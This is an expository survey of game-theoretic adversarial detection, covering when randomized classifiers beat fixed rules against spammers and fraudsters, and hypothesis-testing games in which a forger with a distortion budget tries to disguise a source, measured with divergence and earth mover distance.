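Brückner's prediction games end with one fixed set of weights, which the filter applies to every message. A fixed rule would be enough if the inputs didn't react, because the expected loss of a random rule is an average over the fixed rules it might pick, and at least one of those does as well as the average. But an attacker who reacts can prepare the ideal disguise against a fixed rule, and has to prepare for several rules at once if the defender draws one at random. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) shows that a random model can beat every fixed one against an "oblivious adversary", an attacker who knows the algorithm and its probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

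### A game of rewards and detection costs

Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender use any rule at all, not just a linear filter. A sender is an attacker with probability p. Innocent senders behave at random, with a distribution both players know, while an attacker chooses a behaviour v that brings a reward R(v). The payoffs are:

Attacker: R(v), minus c_d if the defender flags v

Defender: −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p)/p] · c_fa · (share of innocent senders flagged)

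Here c_d is what the attacker loses if detected, c_fa is the loss from a false alarm, and (1 − p)/p is the number of innocent senders per attacker. The defender gains c_d by catching an attacker, because this prevents future harm.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This fits a malicious app that has already collected its users' data by the time the store removes it, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, where a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

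Suppose an attacker can post mild content, with a reward of 1, or strong content, with a reward of 2. Detection costs the attacker 3, one sender in five is an attacker, innocent senders look strong 10% of the time, and a false alarm costs 3. There are four innocent senders per attacker, so flagging everything that looks strong costs the defender 4 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 in false alarms. Flagging mild content would cost 10.8 and gain at most 3, so the defender never does that. These are the remaining options:

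| | Attacker posts mild content | Attacker posts strong content |
|---|---|---|
| Defender flags nothing | Attacker 1, defender −1 | Attacker 2, defender −2 |
| Defender flags strong content | Attacker 1, defender −2.2 | Attacker −1, defender −0.2 |

If the defender flags nothing, the attacker posts strong content. The defender then does better by flagging it, so the attacker switches to mild content, and the defender stops flagging to avoid false alarms. One side can always gain by switching, so no cell is a Nash equilibrium.

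As in the game of text and images, each player is indifferent between its two options at the mixed equilibrium. If the defender flags strong content with probability q, posting it gives the attacker an average payoff of 2 − 3q. This equals the payoff of 1 from mild content when q = ⅓. If the attacker posts strong content with probability a, flagging it brings the defender a gain of 3a and a loss of 1.2, which are equal when a = 0.4.

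Out of 1,000 senders, 200 are attackers, and 80 of them post strong content. Of the 800 innocent senders, 80 also post content that looks strong. Strong-looking content is therefore equally likely to come from an attacker or an innocent sender. A correct flag gains exactly as much as a false alarm loses.

The defender's payoff is −1.4 per attacker. If the defender had to announce a fixed rule, the best payoff would be −2, from flagging nothing.

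### Turning it into a zero-sum game

The two payoffs don't add up to zero, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. But the attacker can't affect the false alarms, so adding the defender's loss from them to the attacker's payoff leaves every best response, and therefore every equilibrium, unchanged. In the example, the attacker's payoffs in the bottom row become 2.2 and 0.2, the negatives of the defender's.

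This makes the equilibrium much easier to compute than in a general two-player game, because linear programming solves zero-sum games in polynomial time.

Randomising at equilibrium also guarantees the defender a minimum payoff. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy maximises a player's worst-case payoff, so the defender in the example gets at least −1.4 even if the attacker is irrational or runs an automated script. This partly answers Dalvi's worry that spammers don't play optimally. However, the defender could do better by exploiting an attacker's mistakes. Against an attacker who always posts strong content, the defender could get −0.2 by always flagging it. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest first picking out attackers with a consistent pattern, then randomising against the rest.

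### Random thresholds and imitation

With n possible behaviours, there are 2ⁿ rules for which ones to flag, but the defender needs only n + 1 of them. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward, flagging a behaviour v if its reward R(v) is at least some value t. The payoffs depend only on the defender's probability of flagging each behaviour. At equilibrium, that probability never needs to fall as the reward rises, and the defender can produce any such pattern by drawing the threshold at random.

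Number the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, from lowest to highest. Away from the ends of the range that the players use, the probabilities are:

Defender sets the threshold at rᵢ: (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

Attacker chooses reward rᵢ: [(1 − p)/p] · (c_fa/c_d) · (share of innocent senders at rᵢ)

To illustrate both formulas, suppose strong content comes in two kinds, with rewards of 2 and 3, which 6% and 4% of innocent senders resemble. The defender sets the threshold at 2 a third of the time, sets it at 3 a third of the time, and otherwise flags nothing. It therefore flags content worth 2 a third of the time and content worth 3 two thirds of the time, and either kind earns the attacker 1 on average. The attacker posts the two kinds 24% and 16% of the time, and mild content otherwise. It imitates innocent senders only within strong content, where it keeps their three-to-two ratio between the two kinds.

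A standard classifier such as logistic regression draws a straight boundary regardless of the attacker's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that if the reward doesn't have that shape, the classifier must be suboptimal, however well the defender trains it.

In one numerical example from Dritsoula and colleagues, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and innocent users average 20. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected. With their other figures, the formulas imply that attackers make at least 23 accesses and that the defender flags a user who makes r accesses with probability (r − 23)/120. Even a user who makes 100 accesses would go unflagged 36% of the time, although innocent users practically never make that many. Dritsoula and colleagues call such leniency "somewhat counter-intuitive". It does the defender almost no harm at equilibrium, because attackers hardly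 ever make that many accesses. But always flagging 60 or more accesses would cause almost no false alarms and would protect better against an attacker who strays from the equilibrium, so a sensible defender would randomise only where the access counts of attackers and innocent users overlap.

### Adding noise to both players

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) added randomness to Brückner's game. The defender draws the filter's weights from a normal distribution, and the attacker draws each altered message from another. Each player chooses the means and variances of its own distribution to minimise its expected cost. For an SVM, this game always has an equilibrium, but it may have more than one. Rota Bulò and colleagues did not force the equilibrium to be unique, because that would require higher penalties on large weights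 or on alterations, which could make the filter less secure.

They compared their filter with an ordinary SVM, Brückner's Nash SVM and a worst-case SVM, measuring the share of attacks each caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The simulated attacker knew the classifier perfectly and could make larger and larger changes.

| Test | Result under attack |
|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 3s | About level with the Nash SVM |
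| Handwritten 6s and 7s | About level with the worst-case SVM, and ahead of the Nash SVM |
| Spam (TREC 2007) | The new filter and the worst-case SVM were more secure than the other two |
| Malware in PDF files | As for spam, but both caught slightly fewer attacks when nobody altered the files |

These results are weak evidence for randomising. Each player's cost in this game is convex in that player's own move, so varying the move around its average can raise the expected cost but never lower it. At equilibrium, both players choose the smallest variance allowed, so they randomise only because the experimenters set that minimum above zero. Rota Bulò and colleagues credit the improvement on spam to more even weights, which force the spammer to change more words, but they leave open how the robustness relates to the use of probability distributions.

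### The dispute over small changes

Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether randomness protects image classifiers against small changes to the input. Pinot and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic classifier in their game, some random classifier performs better. Their random classifier was 55% accurate under a strong adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training, a standard defence that trains on attacked images.

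Meunier and colleagues illustrate the idea with an input that two classifiers both label correctly. An attacker can fool either classifier by moving the input, but no single move fools both. If the defender picks a classifier at random, every attack fails half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that later tests by other researchers found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than first claimed. The paper proves that, under attack, picking one member at random does at least as well as always using the worst member. Averaging the members' scores, however, can do worse than every member on its own.

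Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Suppose the random classifier flags x with probability h(x). A spammer with a hard limit on changes picks the version within that limit that has the lowest h. A deterministic classifier can instead flag x whenever h(x) exceeds a fixed cutoff t, and the spammer's best version is the same for every t. The random classifier's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the deterministic classifiers' error rates over all cutoffs, so at least one cutoff does no worse than the random classifier. In Meunier's example, a rule that flags whatever either classifier flags would stop both attacks on a spam message, though it might raise more false alarms elsewhere.

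This result differs from the example with mild and strong content, where randomising raised the defender's payoff from −2 to −1.4, because the attackers want different things. Under a hard limit, every permitted disguise that works is equally good for the attacker. In Dritsoula's game, a safer choice earns the attacker less, so the best choice depends on the threshold: strong content if the defender flags nothing, mild content if the defender flags strong content. In Pinot's game, making changes also lowers the attacker's payoff. For a yes-or-no detector, randomness can therefore help if attackers have to give something up to avoid detection. If they only have to stay within a limit, a good enough fixed rule exists, although training isn't guaranteed to find it.

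With more than two classes, randomising can help even in the hard limit. Suppose an attacker can alter pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox so that any two of them become the same ambiguous image, but no single image can come from all three. A fixed classifier has to give each ambiguous image one label, so it can protect at most one of the three pictures. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two labels gets each picture right half the time, which raises accuracy under attack from a third to a half. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identified three conditions that the data must meet before randomness can help, and concluded that it can play a crucial role with several classes. This could matter for deciding which of several cameras took a picture, but the argument doesn't apply to a spam filter,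 which has only two classes.

### Attackers who try again

If the defender randomises separately for each message, the attacker can resend. In the example, strong content has a 67% chance of getting past the defender on one attempt and a 96% chance of getting past at least once in three. The model accounts for this by giving the attacker a penalty of 3 for each detection, so a second attempt is worth no more than the first. But a spammer with disposable accounts may lose almost nothing when caught. If the penalty were below 1, strong content would give the attacker a higher payoff than mild content even if the defender flagged all strong content.

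An attacker can defeat a random classifier by trying repeatedly, a problem that Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier is right about an input with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks with every attempt. They tested this effect on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Reusing the same noise for every image made the defence deterministic, and it then withstood repeated attempts better than the original.

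Reusing the same noise instead of drawing it afresh did little harm against attackers who optimise their changes. Smoothing was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used five or more noisy copies. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, but rotating among three patterns restored it.

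These defences work mainly by averaging or cleaning, so they don't need the attacker to be uncertain. Dritsoula's defender does need that uncertainty, and a public, permanent draw would remove it by giving the attacker a fixed rule. The defender can instead keep the draw secret and fix it for each sender, for instance by computing it from the sender's address and a secret key, so that an attacker gains nothing by resending from the same address.

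The attacker can still learn from whether a post passes. Suppose an account survives detection and posts ten times before the next draw. Its owner tries strong content once, continues with it if it passes, and switches to mild content if it doesn't. The first post earns 1 on average and each later one earns ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1, or about 1.67, so the average over all ten is 1.6 instead of 1. More frequent draws reduce this advantage but give the attacker more chances to retry. If all senders share one draw per period, opening a new account no longer gets an attacker a new draw, but a single test account reveals the current rule to every attacker.

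### Inconsistent decisions and unknown costs

Users can also fairly complain about random decisions. In the example, about 27 of the 80 innocent senders who look strong get flagged, while the other 53 get through after doing exactly the same thing. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) accepts that critical decisions should give the same input the same label, and shows how to fix a classifier's noise in advance with little loss of robustness. Making one draw per sender keeps each sender's treatment consistent over time, but senders who behave identically can still be treated differently. Where a second check is available, the defender could also use the draw to decide who must take it, much as airports randomise security patrols. A false alarm would then delay an innocent sender rather than reject them.

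The other practical objection is that nobody knows the payoffs exactly. Randomising can still beat the best fixed rule when the estimates are moderately wrong. If the attacker loses 2 instead of 3 when detected, and the defender gains only 2, then flagging strong content one time in three is too lenient, and the attacker always posts it. The defender gets −1.73, compared with −1.6 for the correct mixture and −2 for the best fixed rule. If the true figure is 1, the one-in-three mixture gives −2.07, slightly worse than flagging nothing. Even when the payoffs are known, the gain from mixing may be small, as it was in the disclosure study by Fenaux and colleagues.

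Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) give a fuller answer in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, where the defender faces several types of attacker and knows only how likely each type is. The rewards for detected and undetected attacks can be anything, so the model covers spam filtering again. In the example, if a flagged message earned nothing and carried no further penalty, the defender would flag strong content half the time and the attacker would post it 60% of the time.

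The solution needs only one number for each type of attacker, the average gain G that the defender will let that type make. For a single type that earns R from an undetected input and nothing from a detected one, the defender flags the input with probability 1 − G/R, or never if R is below G. The defender can find good values of G from a labelled sample, without estimating how innocent senders behave or how common attackers are.

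Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated this with 284,807 card payments, replacing the recorded frauds with simulated fraudsters who choose the amount. The bank would flag a €700 payment about 90% of the time if a false alarm cost it 0.6% of the payment, but only about 10% of the time if a false alarm cost it 7.4%. The formula gives a G of roughly €70 in the first case and €630 in the second, so the bank's estimate of what it loses by annoying a customer can change a fraudster's expected gain ninefold.

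A defender with no sample to train on can learn from one case at a time. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who can each switch to at most Δ other inputs, and assumes that some rule available to the defender would make no mistakes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a randomising learner can keep its expected mistakes over T cases to the smaller of √(Td) and dΔ, where d measures how varied the available rules are. In the worst case, no learner does much better. If T = 10,000, d = 5 and Δ = 1,000, then √(Td) is about 220 and dΔ is 5,000.

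Roussillon and Loiseau also have a version that learns from one case at a time, but it assumes that the defender finds out after each decision whether the sender was an attacker and, if so, which type. In practice, a bank usually hears about fraud when the customer complains, and the operator of a spam filter may never find out that a blocked message was legitimate.

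## Hypothesis testing against an attacker with a distortion limit

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that a defender doesn't need to randomise a yes-or-no detector when the attacker faces only a hard limit on changes. Their proof doesn't help the defender find the right fixed rule, but in one game that rule can be written in one line. Barni and Tondi (2013) devised this game in *The Source Identification Game* for image forensics, where an analyst has to decide where a picture came from while a forger tries to mislead the analyst.

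The defender must decide whether a sequence of n symbols, such as the pixel values of an image, originated from an innocent source X (hypothesis H0) or from the attacker's source Y (hypothesis H1). Both sources are memoryless, which means that each symbol is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, P_X or P_Y. The attacker sees the sequence from Y and may alter it, provided the total distortion is at most nL, where L is the limit on average distortion per symbol. The defender sees only the resulting sequence.

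The game is zero-sum, and the payoff is the probability of a miss. The defender may use any rule whose false alarm probability is at most 2^(−λn), where n is the sequence length. A larger false-alarm exponent λ requires this bound to fall faster as n grows.

In the example below, the innocent source emits 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while the attacker's source emits 0 and 1 with equal probability. Changing a symbol counts as a distortion of 1, so L = 0.1 lets the attacker change up to a tenth of the symbols.

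### Frequencies and divergence

Barni and Tondi allow the defender to look only at how often each symbol occurs in a sequence, ignoring the order. Information theorists call this set of frequencies the type of the sequence. The type of 0110111010 is 40% zeros and 60% ones.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a set of frequencies P is from a distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over every symbol a

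A sequence with equal numbers of zeros and ones has a divergence from the innocent source of 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3), or 0.126 bits. The divergence falls to 0.033 bits with 60% ones and to zero with 70%. The divergence in the other direction, of 70% ones from a fair coin, is slightly smaller, at 0.119 bits.

The probability that a source with distribution Q produces a sequence of length n with frequencies P is about 2^(−nD(P‖Q)), so the divergence D(P‖Q) gives the rate at which this probability shrinks as n grows. For 70 ones in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the formula gives 1 in 3,700, but the true probability is 1 in 43,000. The formula therefore estimates individual probabilities poorly. However, its error is never more than a factor of (n + 1)^k, where k is the number of different symbols, and a factor of that size does not affect the exponential rate in the long run.

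### Why one rule is best against every attack

The defender's best rule is to accept H0 if

D(type of the sequence ‖ P_X) < λ − k log₂(n + 1) / n

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows. With λ = 0.033 and very large n, the defender in the example accepts any sequence with about 60% to 79% ones.

No other rule that respects the cap on false alarms does better. Suppose such a rule flags sequences with frequencies P. The innocent source produces these frequencies with probability at least 2^(−nD(P‖P_X)) / (n + 1)^k. All of that probability counts as false alarms, so it can't exceed 2^(−λn). Taking logarithms shows that D(P‖P_X) must be at least λ − k log₂(n + 1)/n, so the divergence rule flags P too.

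The divergence rule therefore flags every sequence that any permitted rule would flag, whatever the attacker sends. This makes it a dominant strategy, but only for long sequences. Its own false alarm probability can exceed the cap by a factor of at most (n + 1)^(2k), though the exponent still tends to λ as the sequences get longer.

The argument depends on the attacker leaving innocent sequences alone, because the attack then has no effect on false alarms.

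An attacker who knows that the defender uses this rule should alter the sequence so that its type has the smallest possible divergence from P_X within the distortion limit. If a sequence of 1,000 symbols has 500 ones and L = 0.1, the attacker changes 100 zeros to ones, which lowers the divergence from 0.126 to 0.033. With L = 0.3, the attacker would change only 200 zeros, because the sequence would then have 70% ones, exactly matching the innocent source.

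P_Y appears in neither strategy, so it makes no difference whether the players know it, as Barni and Tondi (2013) point out in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*. An analyst can use the best test for genuine pictures without a model of the forgeries, although P_Y still determines how often the test succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to know λ either, and gains nothing by randomising, because the defender's rule doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

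In a version of the game where both players may randomise, Tondi and colleagues later found an attack that is also dominant and doesn't require the attacker to know P_X. One such attack picks at random among all the permitted ways of redistributing the symbols. Their number grows only polynomially with n, so the best one is picked often enough to leave the miss exponent unchanged. The exponent doesn't distinguish an attack that works one time in a thousand from one that always works, although the first is much worse in practice.

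### The sources an attacker can disguise

The indistinguishability region is the set of sources that the attacker can disguise as X. A source belongs to it if permitted changes can bring its frequencies within a divergence of λ from P_X.

With λ = 0.033, the defender accepts sequences with 60% to 79% ones. An attacker who may change a tenth of the symbols can bring any sequence with 50% to 89% ones into that range. The region therefore contains every source that emits 1 with a probability from 0.5 to 0.89, with the fair coin just inside its lower edge.

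If P_Y is in the region, the miss exponent is zero, so the probability of a miss doesn't shrink exponentially however long the sequence is. If P_Y is outside, the attacker needs luck. The source has to produce unusual frequencies that are within reach of the acceptance range, and the most likely of these determines the miss exponent:

ε = the smallest D(P‖P_Y) over all P in the region

A defender who accepts a smaller false-alarm exponent λ can narrow the acceptance range. As λ tends to zero, the range shrinks to 70% ones and the region shrinks to between 60% and 80%, which no longer includes the fair coin. Requiring λ to be 0.033 halves the distortion the attacker needs, compared with this limit.

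In their early papers, Barni and Tondi fixed λ in advance and asked only whether ε was positive, which favours one error over the other without much reason. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014), they instead let λ tend to zero and say that the defender wins if both exponents can be positive, however small. The outcome then depends on how much distortion it takes to turn P_Y into P_X.

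### Moving earth

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with the least work. If P_Y is a set of piles of earth, one for each symbol, with heights equal to the symbols' probabilities, then P_X is another arrangement of the same amount of earth. Moving a unit of earth from pile i to pile j takes d(i, j) units of work, which in the game is the distortion from changing symbol i into symbol j.

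A transport plan S(i, j) specifies how much earth goes from each pile to each other pile. The amounts leaving pile i, including what stays put, must add up to P_Y(i), and the amounts arriving at j must add up to P_X(j). The lowest possible total cost is the earth mover distance:

EMD(P_Y, P_X) = the smallest Σ S(i, j) d(i, j) over all valid plans

An attack on a long sequence is also a transport plan, since S(i, j) is the share of symbols that the attacker changes from i to j. If the earth mover distance between the two sources is at most L, the attacker can make them look alike. If it is greater, the defender can tell them apart by choosing a small enough λ. The security margin between two sources is therefore their earth mover distance.

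With two symbols there is little to optimise. The fair coin's proportion of ones must rise by 0.2, so the attacker changes that fraction of the symbols from 0 to 1, and the margin is 0.2. In general, the margin between two binary sources that emit 1 with probabilities p and q is |p − q|.

Suppose instead that pixels have three brightness levels:

| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's source | 50% | 30% | 20% |
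| Innocent source | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The attacker could move 30% of the pixels straight from level 0 to level 2, or move 30% from 0 to 1 and the 30% originally at level 1 up to 2. If distortion is the average number of levels a pixel moves, both options give 0.6. If it is the average squared distance, the first gives 1.2 and the second still gives 0.6.

The north-west corner rule finds the short moves. It starts with the lowest level in each row and moves as much earth as possible from the attacker's pile to the innocent one. When the attacker's pile is empty, the rule goes to the next pile in that row, and when the innocent pile is full, it goes to the next one in the innocent row. Here 20% goes from the first pile to level 0 and 30% to level 1, and then the second and third piles fill level 2. No two moves cross, and if distortion is a convex function of distance, uncrossing two moves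 never raises the total. The rule takes at most as many steps as there are piles in both rows, which is 512 for two histograms with 256 grey levels each.

Some margins need no algorithm. If both sources are Gaussian and distortion is squared error, the margin is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

To make zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 3 imitate noise with a standard deviation of 2, the attacker needs a mean squared change of 1, which comes from multiplying every sample by two thirds. The same formula holds for two Laplacian sources, or any other pair whose distributions differ only in position and scale.

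The margin is the same whichever source is innocent, because transforming either source's distribution into the other's takes the same amount of distortion. The error exponents usually change when the sources swap roles, because divergence is not symmetric.

### How the defender's advantage runs out

As λ tends to zero, the best miss exponent becomes the smallest divergence from P_Y among the sources within a distance L of P_X. For the fair coin with L = 0.1, the closest such source emits 60% ones. A miss therefore requires the coin to produce 60% ones by chance, after which the attacker changes another tenth of the tosses to ones. The exponent is D(60% ones ‖ fair coin) = 0.029 bits, compared with 0.119 if the attacker can change nothing.

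The last column below roughly estimates the sequence length needed to keep both error rates at 1%. The estimate uses the normal approximation and assumes a rule that flags sequences with too few ones.

| Distortion limit L | Usual share of ones after the attack | Best miss exponent | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.119 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.029 | 500 |
| 0.19 | 69% | 0.0003 | 50,000 |
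| 0.2 | 70% | 0 | No number is enough |

When the attacker's distortion limit is just below the margin, the defender can still win in theory, but needs 400 times as much data as without an attack. A defender with only 500 symbols already struggles when the limit is half the margin. The margin is therefore best understood as the distortion limit beyond which more data stops helping.

Symmetric random noise of the same size does much less harm than an attack, as with Barni's two coins. A faulty channel that flips each symbol from the fair coin with probability 0.2 turns about as many ones into zeros as zeros into ones, so the best miss exponent is still 0.119. The attacker does more harm because the changes all go in one direction. A random channel that left ones alone and flipped 40% of the zeros would also change a fifth of the symbols on average, but its output would be indistinguishable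 from the innocent source. Adding symmetric noise to test data is therefore a poor test of how a detector will cope with an attack.

### Order, memory and sequence length

Counting symbols discards their order. A source that strictly alternates (010101...) has the same symbol frequencies as a fair coin, so the calculated margin between them is zero, although the sequences are easy to tell apart. The model excludes sources with memory, such as this one, but neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly related. A forger who corrects the brightness histogram may well disturb those relations.

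Even with memoryless sources, the attacker can introduce a pattern. If the attacker turns the first 200 zeros of a 1,000-symbol sequence into ones, the sequence will begin with about 400 ones in a row, and a defender who only counts symbols will accept it. Barni and Tondi therefore explicitly assume that the defender uses only symbol frequencies. In the binary example, a careful attacker would spread the changes at random, which leaves hardly any pattern to find.

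Tondi and colleagues say they chose frequencies mainly for simplicity and that the results extend easily to higher-order statistics, such as the frequencies of pairs. The extension may be easy to prove, but it needs much more data. For a million pixels with 256 grey levels, the correction term in the defender's rule is about 0.005 bits. If the defender counts non-overlapping pairs instead, there are 65,536 possible symbols and only 500,000 observations, and the correction rises to about 2.5 bits per pair. Any λ below that makes the threshold negative, so the rule would reject every picture. The correction is a worst-case bound and a practical detector could do better, but the guarantee is useless at that length.

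Calculating the margin also requires a probability distribution for the data. The margin stays the same if the players know the innocent source only from samples, but that source must still fit the model. In their 2021 monograph, Barni and Tondi acknowledge that the theory is hard to apply because precise statistical models of the data are hard to build. They suggest using it to understand how secure a detector can be.

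Most of the classifiers in the previous sections decide from a single input. For that case, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) uses optimal transport to match examples from one class with examples from the other, so that the attacker can make as many of the pairs as possible look the same. If the best matching does this for 60% of the examples, and both classes are equally common, then no classifier can have an error rate below 30% under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this type of bound to more than two classes.

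A defender who can wait for more data when the evidence is unclear does better than one who must decide after n symbols. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who picks each symbol's distribution from a fixed set after seeing the earlier symbols. Suppose the innocent source again emits 1 with probability 0.7, and the attacker can choose any probability from 0.5 to 0.6 for each symbol. With a fixed length, the defender can get a miss exponent of 0.031 with a false-alarm exponent close to zero, or a false-alarm exponent of 0.033 with a miss exponent of zero. A defender who stops only when the evidence is strong enough gets 0.033 for false alarms and 0.031 for misses at the same time, measured against the average number of symbols used.

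The test keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios for the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart, here 0.7 and 0.6, and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. In general, it needs two totals, because the hardest pair can depend on the direction in which the defender measures divergence.

All of these defenders can keep exact counts. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies a detector with only S internal states and finds that its error probability shrinks exponentially with S. Such a detector cannot make up for limited memory by observing a longer sequence.

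### Other limits on the attacker

An average limit lets the attacker concentrate the distortion where it is most useful. A forger who changes a few pixels drastically may stay within the limit and still leave visible specks. Barni and Tondi therefore also solve a version in which no symbol may change by more than L. The defender's best rule stays the same, because its derivation does not depend on the attacker's limit.

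The north-west corner rule also minimises the largest move, so the new margin is the largest move in its plan. In the example with three brightness levels, the margin is 1. A forger who may change every pixel by up to one level can hide the source completely, although 40% of the pixels don't need to change.

When the distortion of each symbol is capped, the margin can depend entirely on rare symbols. Suppose one pixel in a thousand in innocent pictures has brightness 100 and the rest have brightness 0, while the attacker's pictures are completely black. The attacker needs an average distortion of only 0.1 but a cap of 100, because some pixels must change from 0 to 100. An attacker with a cap of 99 loses once pictures have enough pixels. However, the defender can detect the forgery only from the absence of pixels at brightness 100, and pictures need about 4,600 pixels before fewer than 1%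 of innocent ones have none.

The per-symbol cap makes less sense when two symbols can only be the same or different, as in the binary example. A cap of 1 lets the attacker change every symbol and any lower cap prevents all changes, so the margin is 1 for any two different sources, however similar they are.

Sometimes the attacker can't choose which symbols to change. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) considers an adversary who corrupts a random fraction of the samples and a detector that may decline to decide. In the binary example, an attacker given randomly chosen symbols would need to control 40% of the sequence instead of 20%, because half of the symbols it controls are already ones.

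### An attacker who pays for changes

A hard limit treats every change below it as free and every change above it as impossible. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, charge the attacker a price instead. Innocent sequences come from a distribution p. The attacker chooses a distribution q from a set Q, pays c(q), and then has to send whatever q produces. The payoffs are:

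Attacker: probability of a miss − c(q)

Defender: −(probability of a miss + γ × probability of a false alarm)

The weight γ reflects how common attackers are and how much a false alarm matters. As in Brückner's prediction games, the attacker's costs keep the game from being zero-sum.

The game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise, but may not have one otherwise. Yasodharan and Loiseau don't know what the equilibrium looks like in general, and expect it to be hard to compute. They do show that as sequences get longer, the attacker's choice converges to q*, the distribution in Q that carries the smallest penalty for the attacker, and the error rate falls as fast as in an ordinary test between p and q*.

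If a long sequence will expose every option in Q, a disguise with a higher penalty adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success. As the sequence grows, this benefit eventually falls below the extra penalty, however small that penalty is, so the attacker stops trying to hide.

The result requires every option in Q to be closer, in divergence, to q* than to p. Yasodharan and Loiseau give an example where this condition fails. Innocent sequences have 50% ones, and the attacker can choose any share from 60% to 90%, with no penalty at 90%. An ordinary test between 50% and 90% would draw the line at about 73%. An attacker who chose 70% would get past that test. With a penalty of 3 per unit of change, moving from 90% to 70% would carry a penalty of only 0.6, for a gain of nearly 1. The defender therefore has to draw the line lower, which makes false alarms more common. The computed error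 exponent was about 0.032, compared with 0.111 for an ordinary test, using natural logarithms (about 0.046 and 0.16 in bits).

At a price of 10 per unit, the exponent would return to 0.111, because any share below 80% would cost the attacker more than guaranteed success is worth, and all shares of 80% or more are on the far side of the line. A defender in this game therefore has to estimate the attacker's costs, whereas Barni and Tondi's defender needs to know only the innocent source.

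The two models also differ in whether the attacker can win. Yasodharan and Loiseau assume that p isn't in Q, so the attacker can never imitate an innocent source perfectly, and the error rate at equilibrium always tends to zero. With a hard limit above the security margin, the attacker can imitate the source perfectly and the defender loses.

Without the assumption, the margin matters again, but as a penalty on the attacker's payoff. Suppose a guaranteed success is worth 1 to an attacker who starts with the fair coin, can move to any share of ones up to the innocent 70%, and loses 4 per unit of change, or 0.8 for full imitation. If both error rates tended to zero, the defender would accept nearly all sequences with 70% ones, and the attacker could switch to 70% and gain almost 0.2. So the errors can't both vanish at equilibrium. If the penalty were 6 per unit, the attacker would lose 1.2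 by imitating fully, which is more than success is worth, and the defender would win given enough data.

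## Attackers who corrupt training data or innocent samples

So far, we have assumed that the defender in the source identification game knows the innocent source exactly and that the attacker leaves innocent sequences alone. Both assumptions may fail in forensics. An analyst learns what a camera's pictures look like from a sample of them, which someone may have tampered with, and a forger may also want genuine pictures to fail the test.

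### Learning the innocent source from samples

In the version with training data, both players know the innocent source only through a training sequence of N symbols drawn from it. The defender must decide whether the same source also produced a test sequence of n symbols, again using only symbol frequencies. The cap on false alarms, 2^(−λn), must now hold for every possible innocent source, because the defender doesn't know which is the real one.

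Barni and Tondi show that the defender's dominant strategy for long sequences is a generalised likelihood-ratio test. It pools the two sequences and measures how far each one is from the pooled frequencies, U:

h = D(test frequencies ‖ U) + (N/n) · D(training frequencies ‖ U)

The defender accepts H0 if h is below λ − k log₂[(n + 1)(N + 1)] / n, where k is again the number of different symbols. The pooled frequencies describe the single source that best explains both sequences, and 2^(−nh) is roughly the probability that this source would produce two sequences with these frequencies. The defender therefore rejects H0 only when the two sequences would be too improbable even under this source.

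Suppose the training sequence has 70% ones and the test sequence has 50%. The value of h depends on how much training data there is:

| Training symbols per test symbol | h |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.124 |
| Source known exactly | 0.126 |

With very little training data, h is close to zero and the defender accepts almost anything. As the amount of training data grows, the test becomes the divergence rule for a known source.

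Unless the two sets of frequencies are identical, h is smaller than the divergence between them, so the defender accepts more sequences than before for the same λ. With λ = 0.033 and training and test sequences of equal length, the acceptance range widens from 60–79% ones to about 55–83%. An attacker who starts with fair coin flips now has to change only about 5% of the symbols instead of 10%. Barni and Tondi attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having to guard against false alarms for every possible source.

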